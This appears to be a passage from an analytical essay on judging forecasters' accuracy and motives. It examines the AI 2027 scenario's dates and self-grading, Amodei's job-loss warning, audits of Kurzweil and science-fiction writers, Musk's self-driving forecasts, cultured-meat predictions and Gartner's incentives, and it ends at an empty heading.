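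The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror also used a figure that the group's online model produced with every input set to its median. That figure differs from the median of the model's results. Suppose a machine needs two steps, one after the other, and each has an even chance of taking less than two years. If the waiting times are independent and exponentially distributed, the machine has an even chance of being ready within 4.8 years, rather than the four years given by adding the two medians. The median total is longer because a step can overrun its median by decades but can finish at most two years early.

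The model's website used Lifland's inputs by default, and reporters mistook the output for Kokotajlo's opinion. Comparing Kokotajlo's old mode with Lifland's new AGI median gives a delay of seven and a half years, three times the actual delay in Kokotajlo's forecast. Lifland's own median had moved by three and a half years.

The AI Futures Project accepts part of the blame because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. The scenario's web page had no plain note that 2027 was the mode and the medians were somewhat later until 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

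### Why the title kept 2027

On the day AI 2027 launched, Alexander asked in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* whether the authors really thought things would move this fast, and answered "Sort of no". Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved to 2028 while they were writing. They kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and "because it would be annoying to change".

The AI 2027 team began its first draft in January 2024, when Kokotajlo's median was 2027, as it had been since December 2022. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. Lifland said in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, and that the whole team considered 2027 one of the most likely years or close to it. He has also said that the scenario was supposed to represent Kokotajlo's view, because giving one person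 the final say seemed better than design by committee. In hindsight, he thinks pushing for dates between Kokotajlo's view and his own would probably have been reasonable.

He says he also gave some weight to the argument that people needed to hear that things could get crazy very soon, though he isn't sure it affected the decision. He says the scenario's potential to spread wasn't an explicit consideration.

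The authors chose the title *AI 2027* separately, through a survey. Kokotajlo's favourite was *What 2027 Looks Like*, which echoed *What 2026 Looks Like*, a successful scenario he had written in 2021. He ranked *What Superintelligence Looks Like* third, and now thinks it is the only one of his three choices that would have been better than *AI 2027*. Before the survey, others had persuaded him that the title should be short and include "27".

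### Warning of a less-than-even chance

Some readers thought the choice of 2027 was misleading. One critic argued that with medians of 2028 and 2031, the obvious setting was 2029 or 2030, and that picking the most likely year instead was slightly disingenuous. The same critic worried that if 2027 passed quietly, the public would decide that these forecasters were always wrong and ignore the warning. Roulston and Smith included this loss of response in their model of Aesop's fable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than twenty years, also thought the title would damage credibility in 2027 for a short-term gain. Kokotajlo replied that he would probably have changed it if Yudkowsky had complained before the launch.

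The computer scientist Boaz Barak thought the dates in *AI 2027* were too aggressive but saw little harm in the title. He argued that if AI is obviously transforming the world by the end of 2027, nobody will hold the year against the authors, and if it isn't, calling the scenario *AI 2029* wouldn't have helped. His argument omits a middle outcome, in which AI progresses quickly but critics can still point to the missed year.

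Another defender argued that if a serious danger might come much sooner than people expect, it is probably prudent to tell them, even if the chance of its coming that soon is below 50%. He also compared the scenario to a work plan. A manager who writes out each step of a project may get a total of four months but promise it in six, because something that isn't on the list usually goes wrong. A story told month by month similarly tends to leave out unexpected delays, so its author can arrive at an early date without choosing it for effect.

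Few forecasters say outright which kind of error they would rather make. Alexander came close at the launch, when he suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" one and called it "not something we feel safe ruling out". If slower outcomes have an 80% probability, the scenario's date is the 20th percentile of the possible dates. If the loss grows in proportion to the error, that is the best date for someone who thinks predicting a year too late is four times as bad as predicting a year too early. Because Alexander gave the percentile, readers who weigh the errors differently know they need another date.

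In August 2026, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030 and a 90% chance by October 2070. A company that trusts these probabilities should plan for June 2027 if preparing too late would cost it nine times as much as preparing too early, and for the median, January 2030, if both errors would cost the same.

Another participant in these debates, a researcher, has disclosed that she usually states probabilities closer to the ones she would hold if she ignored other experts, because otherwise everyone might end up deferring to everyone else. Her final belief is somewhat more spread out, with a later median. This difference reflects neither the consequences of errors nor a wish to alarm anyone, and readers can allow for it because she has explained it.

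A forecaster can also warn people without having an early median date. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports a discussion between Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil about whether AI would rapidly improve itself until it was more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%, and Erdil put it at around 20%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, yet both thought the danger serious enough that civilisation needs a workable plan. The cost-loss rule would suggest the same, because someone whose threshold for acting is 10%, like the bank's, should prepare on either estimate.

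The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested telling policymakers, in essence, that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This gives policymakers an early date to guard against and a later one to expect. Newspapers often keep only the early date. The headline of Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), for example, gives only 2027, the earliest year in which experts think superintelligence could come. One forecaster could give that a 5% chance and another 60%, and both could agree with the headline.

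The 2027 in the title is best explained as a holdover from an old draft rather than as shading. It matched Kokotajlo's median for almost the whole period of writing, and the authors had a practical reason to keep it. That reason would also have applied if his median had moved to 2026, and the scenario would then have looked cautious. By the time of publication, 2027 was a mode rather than a median, and Alexander said so on the first day.

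There is also some evidence that Kokotajlo believed his dates. In February 2024 he wrote that he expected to need some money within about three years, because he thought the chance of AGI would reach 50% by then. He would have had no reason to plan his finances around 2027 if he had named it only for effect, although this statement was also public.

AI 2027's title is harder to defend than its story. An old draft doesn't explain why the year had to be on the cover, where most people would read it as the authors' central forecast. Lifland says the wish to warn may have contributed, but nobody has shown that it moved the date. His own median was four years later, so in putting his name to the scenario he was endorsing a fast possibility. He didn't shade his forecast, because he published that median, but a reader who saw only the cover couldn't have known his median was later.

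### Grading the scenario

*AI 2027* included numerical predictions so that people could check its scenario. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the numerical predictions for 2025 with events. For each one, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated a pace, where 100% means events kept up with the scenario and 50% means they moved half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 65%.

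That figure depends on how they combined the predictions. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so they first grouped the predictions into categories to stop those seven from dominating. This gave between 58% and 66%, depending on the method. A plain average of the individual predictions would have given 75%, and the median was 84%.

The scenario's predictions were too high in some cases and too low in others. It predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, depending on whether the prediction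 is taken from the graph published with the scenario or from the model behind it. The two differ because the graph contained an error.

A pace of 65% may sound like a failure, but it was close to what Kokotajlo's median implied. In the scenario, AI passes human level in mid-2027, two and a quarter years after publication. His median of 2028 put that three and a quarter years away, so on his central estimate the world would move at about 69% of the scenario's pace. Lifland's median implied 36%. By this measure, reality was moving much faster than Lifland had expected and about as fast as Kokotajlo had. (The comparison is rough, because progress in 2025 needn't continue at the same rate.)

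Critics complained that the average hid the most important component, how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI. In the authors' own February estimate, this was only 17% of what they had predicted. Part of the shortfall arose because they had since lowered their estimate of the starting level. Overestimating that level was an error in the scenario, even if growth since then was on schedule.

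In August, Lifland and colleagues estimated a pace of 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% in his own forecast. At that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. They had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including those about mid-2025 benchmarks, which contained the SWE-bench miss, so the rise from 65% to 75% was not due to acceleration alone. They described the scenario's picture of China in mid-2026 as more of a miss, since they saw no sign that the government had merged the country's AI projects. Their worst numerical error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion.

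Three months later, the comparison reversed for the component the critics cared about, how much AI speeds up AI progress. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR's estimates are right, this speedup is now five months ahead of the scenario.

The authors' public grading of their predictions helps because others can check the spreadsheet, although the authors choose which predictions to include and how to weight them. The grades compare the scenario's pace with that of actual events, but can't establish whether the authors' probabilities were calibrated. If the 2027 scenario was at the 80th percentile for speed, there was an 80% chance that events would move more slowly.

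### Half of entry-level office jobs

On 28 May 2025 the news site Axios reported a warning from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years. This is the best-known forecast about AI and jobs, but Amodei published no medians or probabilities with it. The reporters paraphrased him in the sentence that gives the figures. They quoted him directly as saying that AI companies have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming".

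His forecast gives numbers for the damage and the timing but not for the probability. In January 2026 he repeated the warning about entry-level jobs in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of AI. Near the beginning he cautioned that nothing in the essay was meant to communicate "certainty or even likelihood". This caution applies to all the dangers he discusses, including job losses.

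Readers can't infer a probability from a warning that something "could" happen. The forecaster might think the chance is 5% or 60%, and a government that acts on risks above 10% should prepare only in the second case. Alexander's remark about an 80th-percentile scenario was casual, but it gave his readers a probability.

Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%, but the upper end of that range would probably require AI to destroy many other jobs too, or a wider slump. In May 2025 American unemployment was 4.2%, in a labour force of about 170 million. Raising it to 10% would take roughly ten million more unemployed people. If all of them came from the lost half of entry-level white-collar jobs, there would have to be 20 million such jobs, or about one American job in eight. Raising unemployment to 20% would take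 27 million more unemployed people than in May 2025, and by the same reasoning entry-level white-collar jobs would have to make up a third of all employment.

The claim about jobs could also come true without the claim about unemployment. A company can cut junior posts by not refilling them. Official statistics count people as unemployed only if they have no job, are available for work and have recently looked for it, so they don't count a graduate who can't find an office job and goes back to university or becomes an electrician.

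The window runs from May 2026 to May 2030, so it was still in its first year in December 2026. Suppose someone gave the unemployment forecast a 50% chance of coming true, spread evenly over the window. If unemployment had not reached 10% by the end of November 2026, their probability should fall only to about 47%. If it still had not reached 10% by May 2028, halfway through the window, their probability should be 33%. Critics who already call the forecast a false alarm are therefore judging it too early. Supporters can't count every round of layoffs as a success either, because Amodei predicted a specific level of unemployment rather than just an increase.

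Early evidence can still change the odds that a forecast will come true if it bears on the predicted mechanism. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records to study workers aged 22 to 25. It found that their employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Amodei's warning was about this group and this kind of work. In October 2025, however, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption in the American labour market as a whole since the release of ChatGPT. Both findings can be true, because employment can fall in a small group without noticeably changing the total. Together they offer some support for a weaker version of the claim about jobs and almost none for 10% unemployment. Both studies also cover a period when AI systems were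 much less capable than those of late 2026.

Some critics attribute the warning to Anthropic's commercial interests. In June 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says, and claimed that Amodei considers AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever said this. Huang also has a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to build AI.

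Commercial motives could shade a forecast in either direction. If Amodei convinces employers that AI can do half of their junior office work, he advertises his product and may raise his company's valuation, but he also gives voters a reason to want AI taxed or restricted. In the Axios interview he suggested a tax on AI companies' revenue, which Anthropic and its competitors would have to pay. OpenAI sells a similar product to many of the same customers, yet that June its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said the company had seen no evidence of employers replacing entry-level workers wholesale. If a commercial motive can explain both statements, it is poor evidence of what either man believes.

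### Worried forecasters who guessed too low

Advocacy is easier to examine when many people forecast the same outcome and the outcome is known within a year. AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, ran a forecasting survey for 2025. Most of its 421 forecasters were worried about AI. If people who fear a technology exaggerate its progress, the survey's forecasts should have been too high.

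The respondents, who were worried about AI, greatly underestimated revenue. Their median forecast put the leading AI companies' combined annualised revenue at $16 billion by the end of the year, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. AI Futures Project notes that they overestimated performance on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, predicting a best score of 88% when the actual one was 81%.

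Respondents' benchmark forecast was too high, and their revenue forecast was little more than half the true figure. The difficulty of forecasting seems to explain these errors best, since revenue was growing several-fold a year and benchmark scores get harder to raise as they near the maximum. A general wish to make AI progress look faster would have pushed both forecasts up. A tendency to exaggerate only what frightened them could explain why respondents overestimated benchmark scores but not revenue, which isn't frightening in itself. It wouldn't explain why they underestimated revenue by so much.

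Ajeya Cotra, who has long researched the risks of advanced AI, made a similar error in 2026. In January she forecast the length of the software tasks that AI could complete with 50% reliability by the end of the year. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes that forecast as clearly too conservative by early March. She had also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Within months she thought that prediction had failed too, although the case was more ambiguous on a closer look.

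A reader can't tell which way to correct a forecaster's numbers just from knowing that she is worried. Halving the AI Digest respondents' revenue forecast to allow for alarmism would have given $8 billion, about a quarter of the actual amount. The survey also can't establish that worried forecasters' numbers should be raised, because it had 421 revenue forecasts but only one outcome to compare them with. A single year of unusually fast sales would have made most of those forecasts too low, whatever the respondents felt about AI.

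## The records of technology pundits

In 1999 the American inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which includes a chapter describing life in 2009. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil put his accuracy at 86%. A panel of volunteers put it at 42%. The programmer Dan Luu, using a different list of Kurzweil's predictions, arrived at 7%.

A book like Kurzweil's gives an auditor more than a hundred outcomes to check, whereas AI Digest's survey gave only one per question. But auditors must make several choices before calculating a hit rate, and those choices can affect the rate more than anything the pundit wrote.

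### How an audit works

The auditor has to decide what counts as one prediction. Early in 2010, Kurzweil counted 108 predictions for 2009 in one of his books, and that October he counted 147 in the same book. The researcher Stuart Armstrong counted 63 paragraphs of predictions and split them into 172 statements for volunteers to judge. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports their verdicts. One statement was that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and another was that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first false and the second true. The two statements would have failed as a single prediction but scored 50% when counted separately, although nobody needed foresight to expect conventional local roads.

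Even identifying the predictions is difficult. Spicer, in *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, asked a language model to extract them from one newspaper article by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. The model found between 6 and 17, depending on the run. A later model's counts varied less, from 12 to 17.

Forecasters who grade their own predictions want a good score, and they may judge what they meant rather than what they wrote. Volunteers have less at stake, but they may not know how common a technology is outside their own homes. One reader of Armstrong's audit suggested testing graders for leniency by showing some of them a prediction and others its opposite. If 60% of the first group accept "most people dictate their text" and 60% of the second accept "most people do not dictate their text", the graders are too lenient.

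A hit rate also needs a baseline. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, because Caplan mostly bets against other people's dramatic claims. If such claims come true 5% of the time, anyone who always bets against them will be right 95% of the time. By contrast, someone who gets 40% of predictions right when each had a one-in-ten chance of coming true knows a great deal. Nobody recorded the chances in 1999, so auditors who already know the outcomes have to guess how hard each prediction was.

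Kurzweil's admirers often cite his 1990 prediction that portable computers would connect people to international networks of libraries and information services. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), by the science journalist John Rennie, points out that in 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. Kurzweil was right, but his prediction required less foresight than it suggests.

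### Are cables disappearing?

Kurzweil predicted that cables would be "disappearing" in 2009, and that pointing devices, microphones, displays, printers and the occasional keyboard would use short-distance wireless connections. He graded this prediction correct, arguing that wireless devices were spreading and that he had never said cables would be gone.

Armstrong saw that his own desk was full of cables but called the prediction weakly true because wireless components had become more common. One of his readers went through the list device by device, found that displays were nearly all wired, and thought the prediction mostly wrong. Another called it false because wired mice, displays and printers still outnumbered wireless ones.

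These graders mostly agree about what was on people's desks. They disagree about whether "are disappearing" describes a trend or a state of affairs, and about how many parts of a prediction have to be right. If each of the five devices independently had an 80% chance of going wireless, a grader who requires all five would pass the prediction 33% of the time, while one who requires at least three would pass it 94% of the time.

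### Kurzweil's grades

| Graders | Year described | Predictions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Volunteers on the site Youtopia | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |

(The rows don't add up to 100% because some predictions were partly right or too vague to decide. The volunteers' figures include "weakly" true and false, and are shares of all their verdicts.)

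Kurzweil's 86% includes 12 predictions that he called "essentially correct", meaning that he expected them to come true within a year or two. This allowance favours forecasters whose dates are too early, because their near misses count as successes. A date that is too late usually counts as correct without the allowance, because a technology that arrived in 2005 is still in use in 2009.

Kurzweil defends the allowance by saying his critics expected the technologies he predicted to arrive decades later or never. That is a fair reply to someone who doubted they would arrive at all. But he also says he took up forecasting because most inventions fail due to bad timing. As IEEE Spectrum notes, a business relying on his dates for self-driving cars or speech translation could have been in trouble.

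Timing explains only a small part of the gap between Kurzweil and the volunteers. His score for himself is still 78% when the 12 late predictions count as misses, and Armstrong's volunteers also accepted anything that had come true by 2011. Most of the gap comes from Kurzweil's generous readings of his own predictions. For example, he marked "most portable computers do not have keyboards" correct by counting cameras and music players as computers.

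He also complains that critics pick out his failures. One had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones, and left out more than a hundred others. He is right that such a selection can't measure accuracy. An audit of the whole chapter avoids this problem, but Luu's 7% figure has it too. Luu judged four of 59 predictions on a Wikipedia list correct, and the people who compile such lists have little reason to include dull predictions.

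The volunteers' audit has weaknesses too. One volunteer graded all 172 statements and supplied about a third of the verdicts, although giving each volunteer equal weight barely changed the result. The Youtopia volunteers did not grade a random selection. Neither group had a baseline, so Armstrong's view that even 30% is much better than chance rests on his impression that the predictions were specific.

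In 2020 Armstrong recruited 34 volunteers to grade the same book's predictions for 2019. Karnofsky reports in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that 52% of their verdicts were outright "false", and that verdicts on the false side outnumbered those on the true side by almost three to one. Kurzweil was especially over-optimistic about virtual reality. He predicted that a fully convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available by 2019, and every volunteer who judged this claim called it false.

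Luu objected that these percentages are shares of all the graders' verdicts rather than shares of the predictions. If 12% of graders call each statement true, the total is 12% true, even though no statement comes close to a majority. He instead averaged the grades for each statement, on a scale from 1 for true to 5 for false, and only three of the 105 statements rounded to "true". But averaging pulls grades towards the middle. If 80% of graders call a statement true and the rest call it false, its average is 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true". Similarly, only 32 statements (30%) round to "false" by Luu's method. The median grade for each statement would have been a better summary.

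Kurzweil's dates were usually too early, and he has commercial reasons to excite people. He sells books and speeches, and co-founded Singularity University, which in 2010 charged $15,000 for nine days of training. But he says he uses the same trends to time his own inventions. He also has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires convincing judges that it is human. This is some evidence that he believes his dates. His errors seem to come more from trusting one big idea, as Tetlock's less accurate experts did, than from exaggerating to sell.

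### Three science-fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. Sceptics asked how well earlier thinkers had predicted the future, so he asked the consultancy Arb Research to check the predictions of Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for entertaining fiction rather than for accurate forecasts.

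Arb collected about a third of their nonfiction and ignored the novels. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb gave each undated one the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead. The last column, which adds the ambiguous cases and near misses to the total, isn't in Karnofsky's article.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, ignoring unclear cases | Right, as a share of all |
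|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read passages from books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Arb rated the difficulty of each prediction from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). Of the predictions rated 4 or 5, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, while Heinlein got one right and 16 wrong.

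Karnofsky concludes that the overall record is "fine". He thinks Asimov did impressively and Heinlein badly, but says that he has no benchmark and is making a judgement call.

Luu thinks Karnofsky repeatedly judges forecasting records too generously. The LessWrong post *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions* (2022) quotes his complaint that Karnofsky used "a very generous interpretation" of Armstrong's panels, but its writer says they would evaluate track records quite differently from Luu. Luu also objects that Karnofsky leaves out the science-fiction writers' near misses, even though these predictions were wrong. He thinks Arb gave credit for passages that predict nothing, such as a string of questions about whether computers would make sport less interesting.

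Arb accepted some corrections. It had credited Heinlein for predicting that a continent-wide radar network with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. A reader pointed out that autopilots are different from such a system, and Arb changed the grade to ambiguous. The reader still thought the prediction was plainly wrong.

Dropping the unclear cases raises the writers' scores by only three to nine percentage points, which doesn't explain the whole disagreement. Stricter grading would lower the scores, but Luu accepts that the three writers would still beat the futurists he reviewed himself. The main disagreement is about what a hit rate of around 40% means. Karnofsky wants to know whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the distant future, and for that purpose 40% on hard questions is encouraging. Luu's question is whether he can rely on a futurist's statements as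 written, and he can't if more than half of them are wrong.

Karnofsky expects today's AI forecasters to do better than past pundits because they spend thousands of hours on their reports, state probabilities and practise calibration. Luu replies that none of this helps if a model's answer depends mostly on one number that somebody guessed, such as how much cheaper computing will become.

A forecaster with a low hit rate can still be well calibrated if they claim no more confidence than that rate supports. About 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a well-known work of futurism by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, were judged accurate in an audit that Karnofsky cites. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser called Kahn and Wiener grossly overconfident because he read them as claiming 90–95% confidence. If they had given every forecast a 45% probability, the same record would have been perfectly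 calibrated. Few pundits give probabilities, so an auditor usually has to guess how confident they were before judging whether they were overconfident.

### Ten predictions a year

State of AI Report (2026) is better suited to an audit because its predictions have one-year deadlines and its writers don't edit them afterwards. The report, founded by the venture capitalist Nathan Benaich, makes about ten predictions each year and grades them in the next edition. It counts 33 of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong.

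The score is therefore 48%, 57% or 67%, depending on whether a partial success counts as zero, half a point or a full point. The choice mattered most for the 2025 predictions, of which two were right, five partly right and three wrong. Like the *AI 2027* team, the writers grade themselves, and they advise readers to treat the partial grades with suspicion.

They did best on what companies would build and sell, at 75% with half credit, and worst on investment and geopolitics, at 38% each. Each of those two categories had only four predictions, so changing one grade would change its score a lot. They say the failures were mostly about timing. In 2023, for example, they predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, but it took longer.

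The writers say their worst recent failure was predicting that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, when investors in fact kept putting money in. An investor's wish to promote AI investment doesn't explain that error, though it may have influenced other forecasts in the list.

### Elon Musk and the self-driving car

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said nearly every year since 2015 that the company's cars will soon drive themselves. He has a commercial interest in saying so, because Tesla has sold a "Full Self-Driving" package since 2016, for as much as $15,000, promising to deliver the software later. These six forecasts are among his best known.

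| Date | Musk's forecast | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | End of 2017 |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road next year | End of 2020 |
| January 2021 | Cars that drive themselves more reliably than people do | End of 2021 |
| January 2022 | Full Self-Driving safer than a human driver | End of 2022 |
| July 2023 | Full Self-Driving better than a human driver | End of 2023 |
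| October 2024 | Owners' cars driving unsupervised in Texas and California | End of 2025 |

At each deadline Tesla still required owners to supervise the car. By that test all six dates were too early.

All six forecasts concern much the same machine, so they may seem to amount to a single failure. But each came after the previous deadline had passed, and an honest forecaster would have taken that into account. If Musk had been stating a calibrated median each time, the chance of being too early six times running would be one in 64. If he had been stating his 25% quantile, it would be 18%. (The calculation treats these six as a fair sample. A proper test would include every forecast he made, since people repeat the failures most.)

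Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020, and by April 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week. Tesla started a small service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and began giving some rides there without one in January 2026. Measured against Tesla's first rides without an employee, Musk's typical forecast was about three and a half years too early, and his 2015 forecast was eight years too early. This measure is generous, because Tesla had only a few such cars in one city, far short of the million robotaxis he had forecast. The typical delay also depends on how often he repeated his forecast, because a forecast made shortly before the event can't be years too early.

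Musk has acknowledged the pattern. In July 2023 he called himself "the boy who cried FSD" (Full Self-Driving), and in October 2024 he said he tends to be "a little optimistic with time frames". Listeners can infer from these remarks that they should adjust his dates later, but not by how much. Neither remark shows that he chose an early date on purpose.

The best evidence about Musk's beliefs comes from inside Tesla. In March 2021, officials at California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company about its software. Their memo records an engineer's view that a Musk tweet did "not match engineering reality" and Tesla's explanation that he was extrapolating from rates of improvement. So at least one engineer thought the software was less capable than Musk publicly claimed. Musk may still have believed his extrapolation, though as a chief executive with a product to sell, he had a commercial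 incentive not to examine it closely.

### Meat without animals

Companies that grow meat from animal cells also raise money by persuading investors that their product is close to market. Neil Dullaghan of the research group Rethink Priorities checked their record in *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic* (2021). He started with a list that journalists at *Mother Jones* had compiled, mostly of statements by companies and a few researchers, and extended it to 273 predictions. Of the 84 that had come due by then, nine were right and 75 were wrong.

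If these forecasters had been stating quantiles under linear loss, their error ratio would have been 75/9, or about 8. Company founders seem unlikely to weigh errors this way, because a founder who predicts too early a date may run out of money, as may the investor who has to keep a laboratory funded.

However, the 11% success rate exaggerates how optimistic the whole group was, because the predictions that come due first are mainly the most optimistic ones. The rate covers predictions that had come due by 2021, such as a company's forecast of 2018, and leaves out later ones, such as a professor's forecast of 2040. The failures also aren't independent, because one obstacle, such as the price of the liquid that feeds the cells, can delay every company at once.

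Salesmanship could plausibly explain the rest, but founders may also have believed what they said, since people who think a product is nearly ready are more likely to start a company to make it.

### Forecasters rewarded for accuracy

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. They forecast threats to humanity and answered many shorter-term questions, debated in teams, and could win prizes for accuracy. They had much less reason than a company founder to make a technology sound close to arriving.

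Superforecasters and experts both expected AI to progress far more slowly than it did. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored the questions that had come due. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. The two groups' Brier scores on this question are 0.95 and 0.84 respectively, where 1 is the worst possible.

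The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions that had come due, so this result doesn't show that experts are generally better. Scores on the four benchmarks also rose together, which makes them closer to one surprise than to four. But the result does show that a large error in one direction needn't come from advocacy. A campaigner who put the chance of an AI gold medal at 50% in 2022 would have scored 0.25, though many people would have dismissed the forecast as alarmism.

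Kurzweil and the cultured-meat companies named dates that were too early, while the tournament's forecasters underestimated AI progress, so no single adjustment would correct all their forecasts.

### Who publishes, and whom people remember

Suppose 100 honest experts study Ruth's code-breaking computer. Their median forecasts centre on eight years, with a log standard deviation of 0.5 between experts. Newspapers want a striking story, so they publish articles only by the ten experts with the earliest dates. All ten have medians below about 4.2 years, and half of them say 3.5 years or less. The public will conclude that experts expect the machine in three or four years, even though every forecast is honest and the typical one is eight years.

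An auditor who later collects those articles will find dates that are probably much too early. By selecting the ten experts for their opinions, the newspapers also selected for the errors behind those opinions. The auditor may suspect the ten of sensationalism, but they might sincerely have overestimated the pace of progress, while experts who overestimated the difficulty were not quoted. If the newspapers had wanted reassurance, the auditor would have found dates that were too late.

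Selection also occurs after the event, because people remember some predictions more than others. If 1,000 pundits each make a different bold prediction with a 5% chance of coming true, about 50 will be right. Publishers then give those 50 book contracts and promote them for their foresight, while the other 950 stop mentioning their predictions. The next bold prediction from each of the 50 still has only a 5% chance of coming true. An auditor will therefore overrate pundits by starting with famous successes and underrate them by starting with famous blunders.

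Karnofsky tried to avoid this by choosing writers who were famous for something else. The idea is good but may not work completely, because readers might forget a science-fiction writer whose imagined future came to look silly. A collection of everything a group of people published before anyone knew the outcome would be safer, but it would still leave out people who had unexciting opinions and never published them.

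An auditor can't infer motive from hit rates alone. Research on company earnings forecasts had further evidence, because analysts' bias was strongest where somebody was about to sell shares. Auditors of technology pundits could look for similar evidence by recording, for each forecast, whether the speaker was raising money, selling a product or campaigning for a law at the time. If a founder's predicted dates get earlier before each funding round and later afterwards, enthusiasm alone is a poor explanation. Dullaghan's list includes both companies and researchers, so someone could start by comparing the dates the two groups gave in the same year.

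## The records of analyst firms and energy agencies

Gartner is the best known of the analyst firms, which sell research, rankings and forecasts both to organisations that buy technology and to the vendors that sell it. Unlike most technology pundits, it discloses who pays it, at least in outline, because it is a listed company, so an auditor can compare its forecasts with its customers' interests.

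### Paid by both sides

In its annual report for 2024, Gartner said technology vendors accounted for "a little under one quarter" of its contract value, which is roughly its annual subscription revenue. Most of the rest comes from organisations that buy technology. The figure excludes other payments from vendors, such as rent for stands at Gartner's conferences.

These customers want different things from a forecast. A hospital's head of IT wants to know whether to buy a new kind of software now or wait two years, and she may want a report to cite if the purchase goes wrong. A vendor wants a good place in Gartner's rankings and a forecast of a large market to show its investors.

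Gartner promises its consulting clients "actionable, objective insight" in its *Annual Report on Form 10-K*. It restricts analysts' investments in the companies they cover and employs an ombudsman to hear complaints. Some vendors still doubt its objectivity. In 2014 the software company NetScout sued Gartner, alleging that vendors who spent more with the firm got better rankings. Connecticut's supreme court ruled for Gartner in 2020 because the law protects rankings as opinions, but it did not decide whether vendors' spending influences them.

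The sociologists Neil Pollock and Robin Williams call these firms "promissory organisations" because they make and sell expectations about technology. In their 2016 book, *How Industry Analysts Shape the Digital Future*, they argue that analysts also help create the markets they describe, by naming a category of product and deciding which vendors belong in it. A forecast that a category will grow may lead buyers to ask for such products and vendors to build them. If the category does grow, an auditor can't easily tell how much of the growth the forecast caused.

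If vendors' money influenced Gartner's forecasts, they should tend to overestimate market sizes and predict dates that are too early. Gartner has less reason to err in this direction for the buyers who pay it, since a buyer loses by adopting a product that isn't ready.

### What the Hype Cycle predicts

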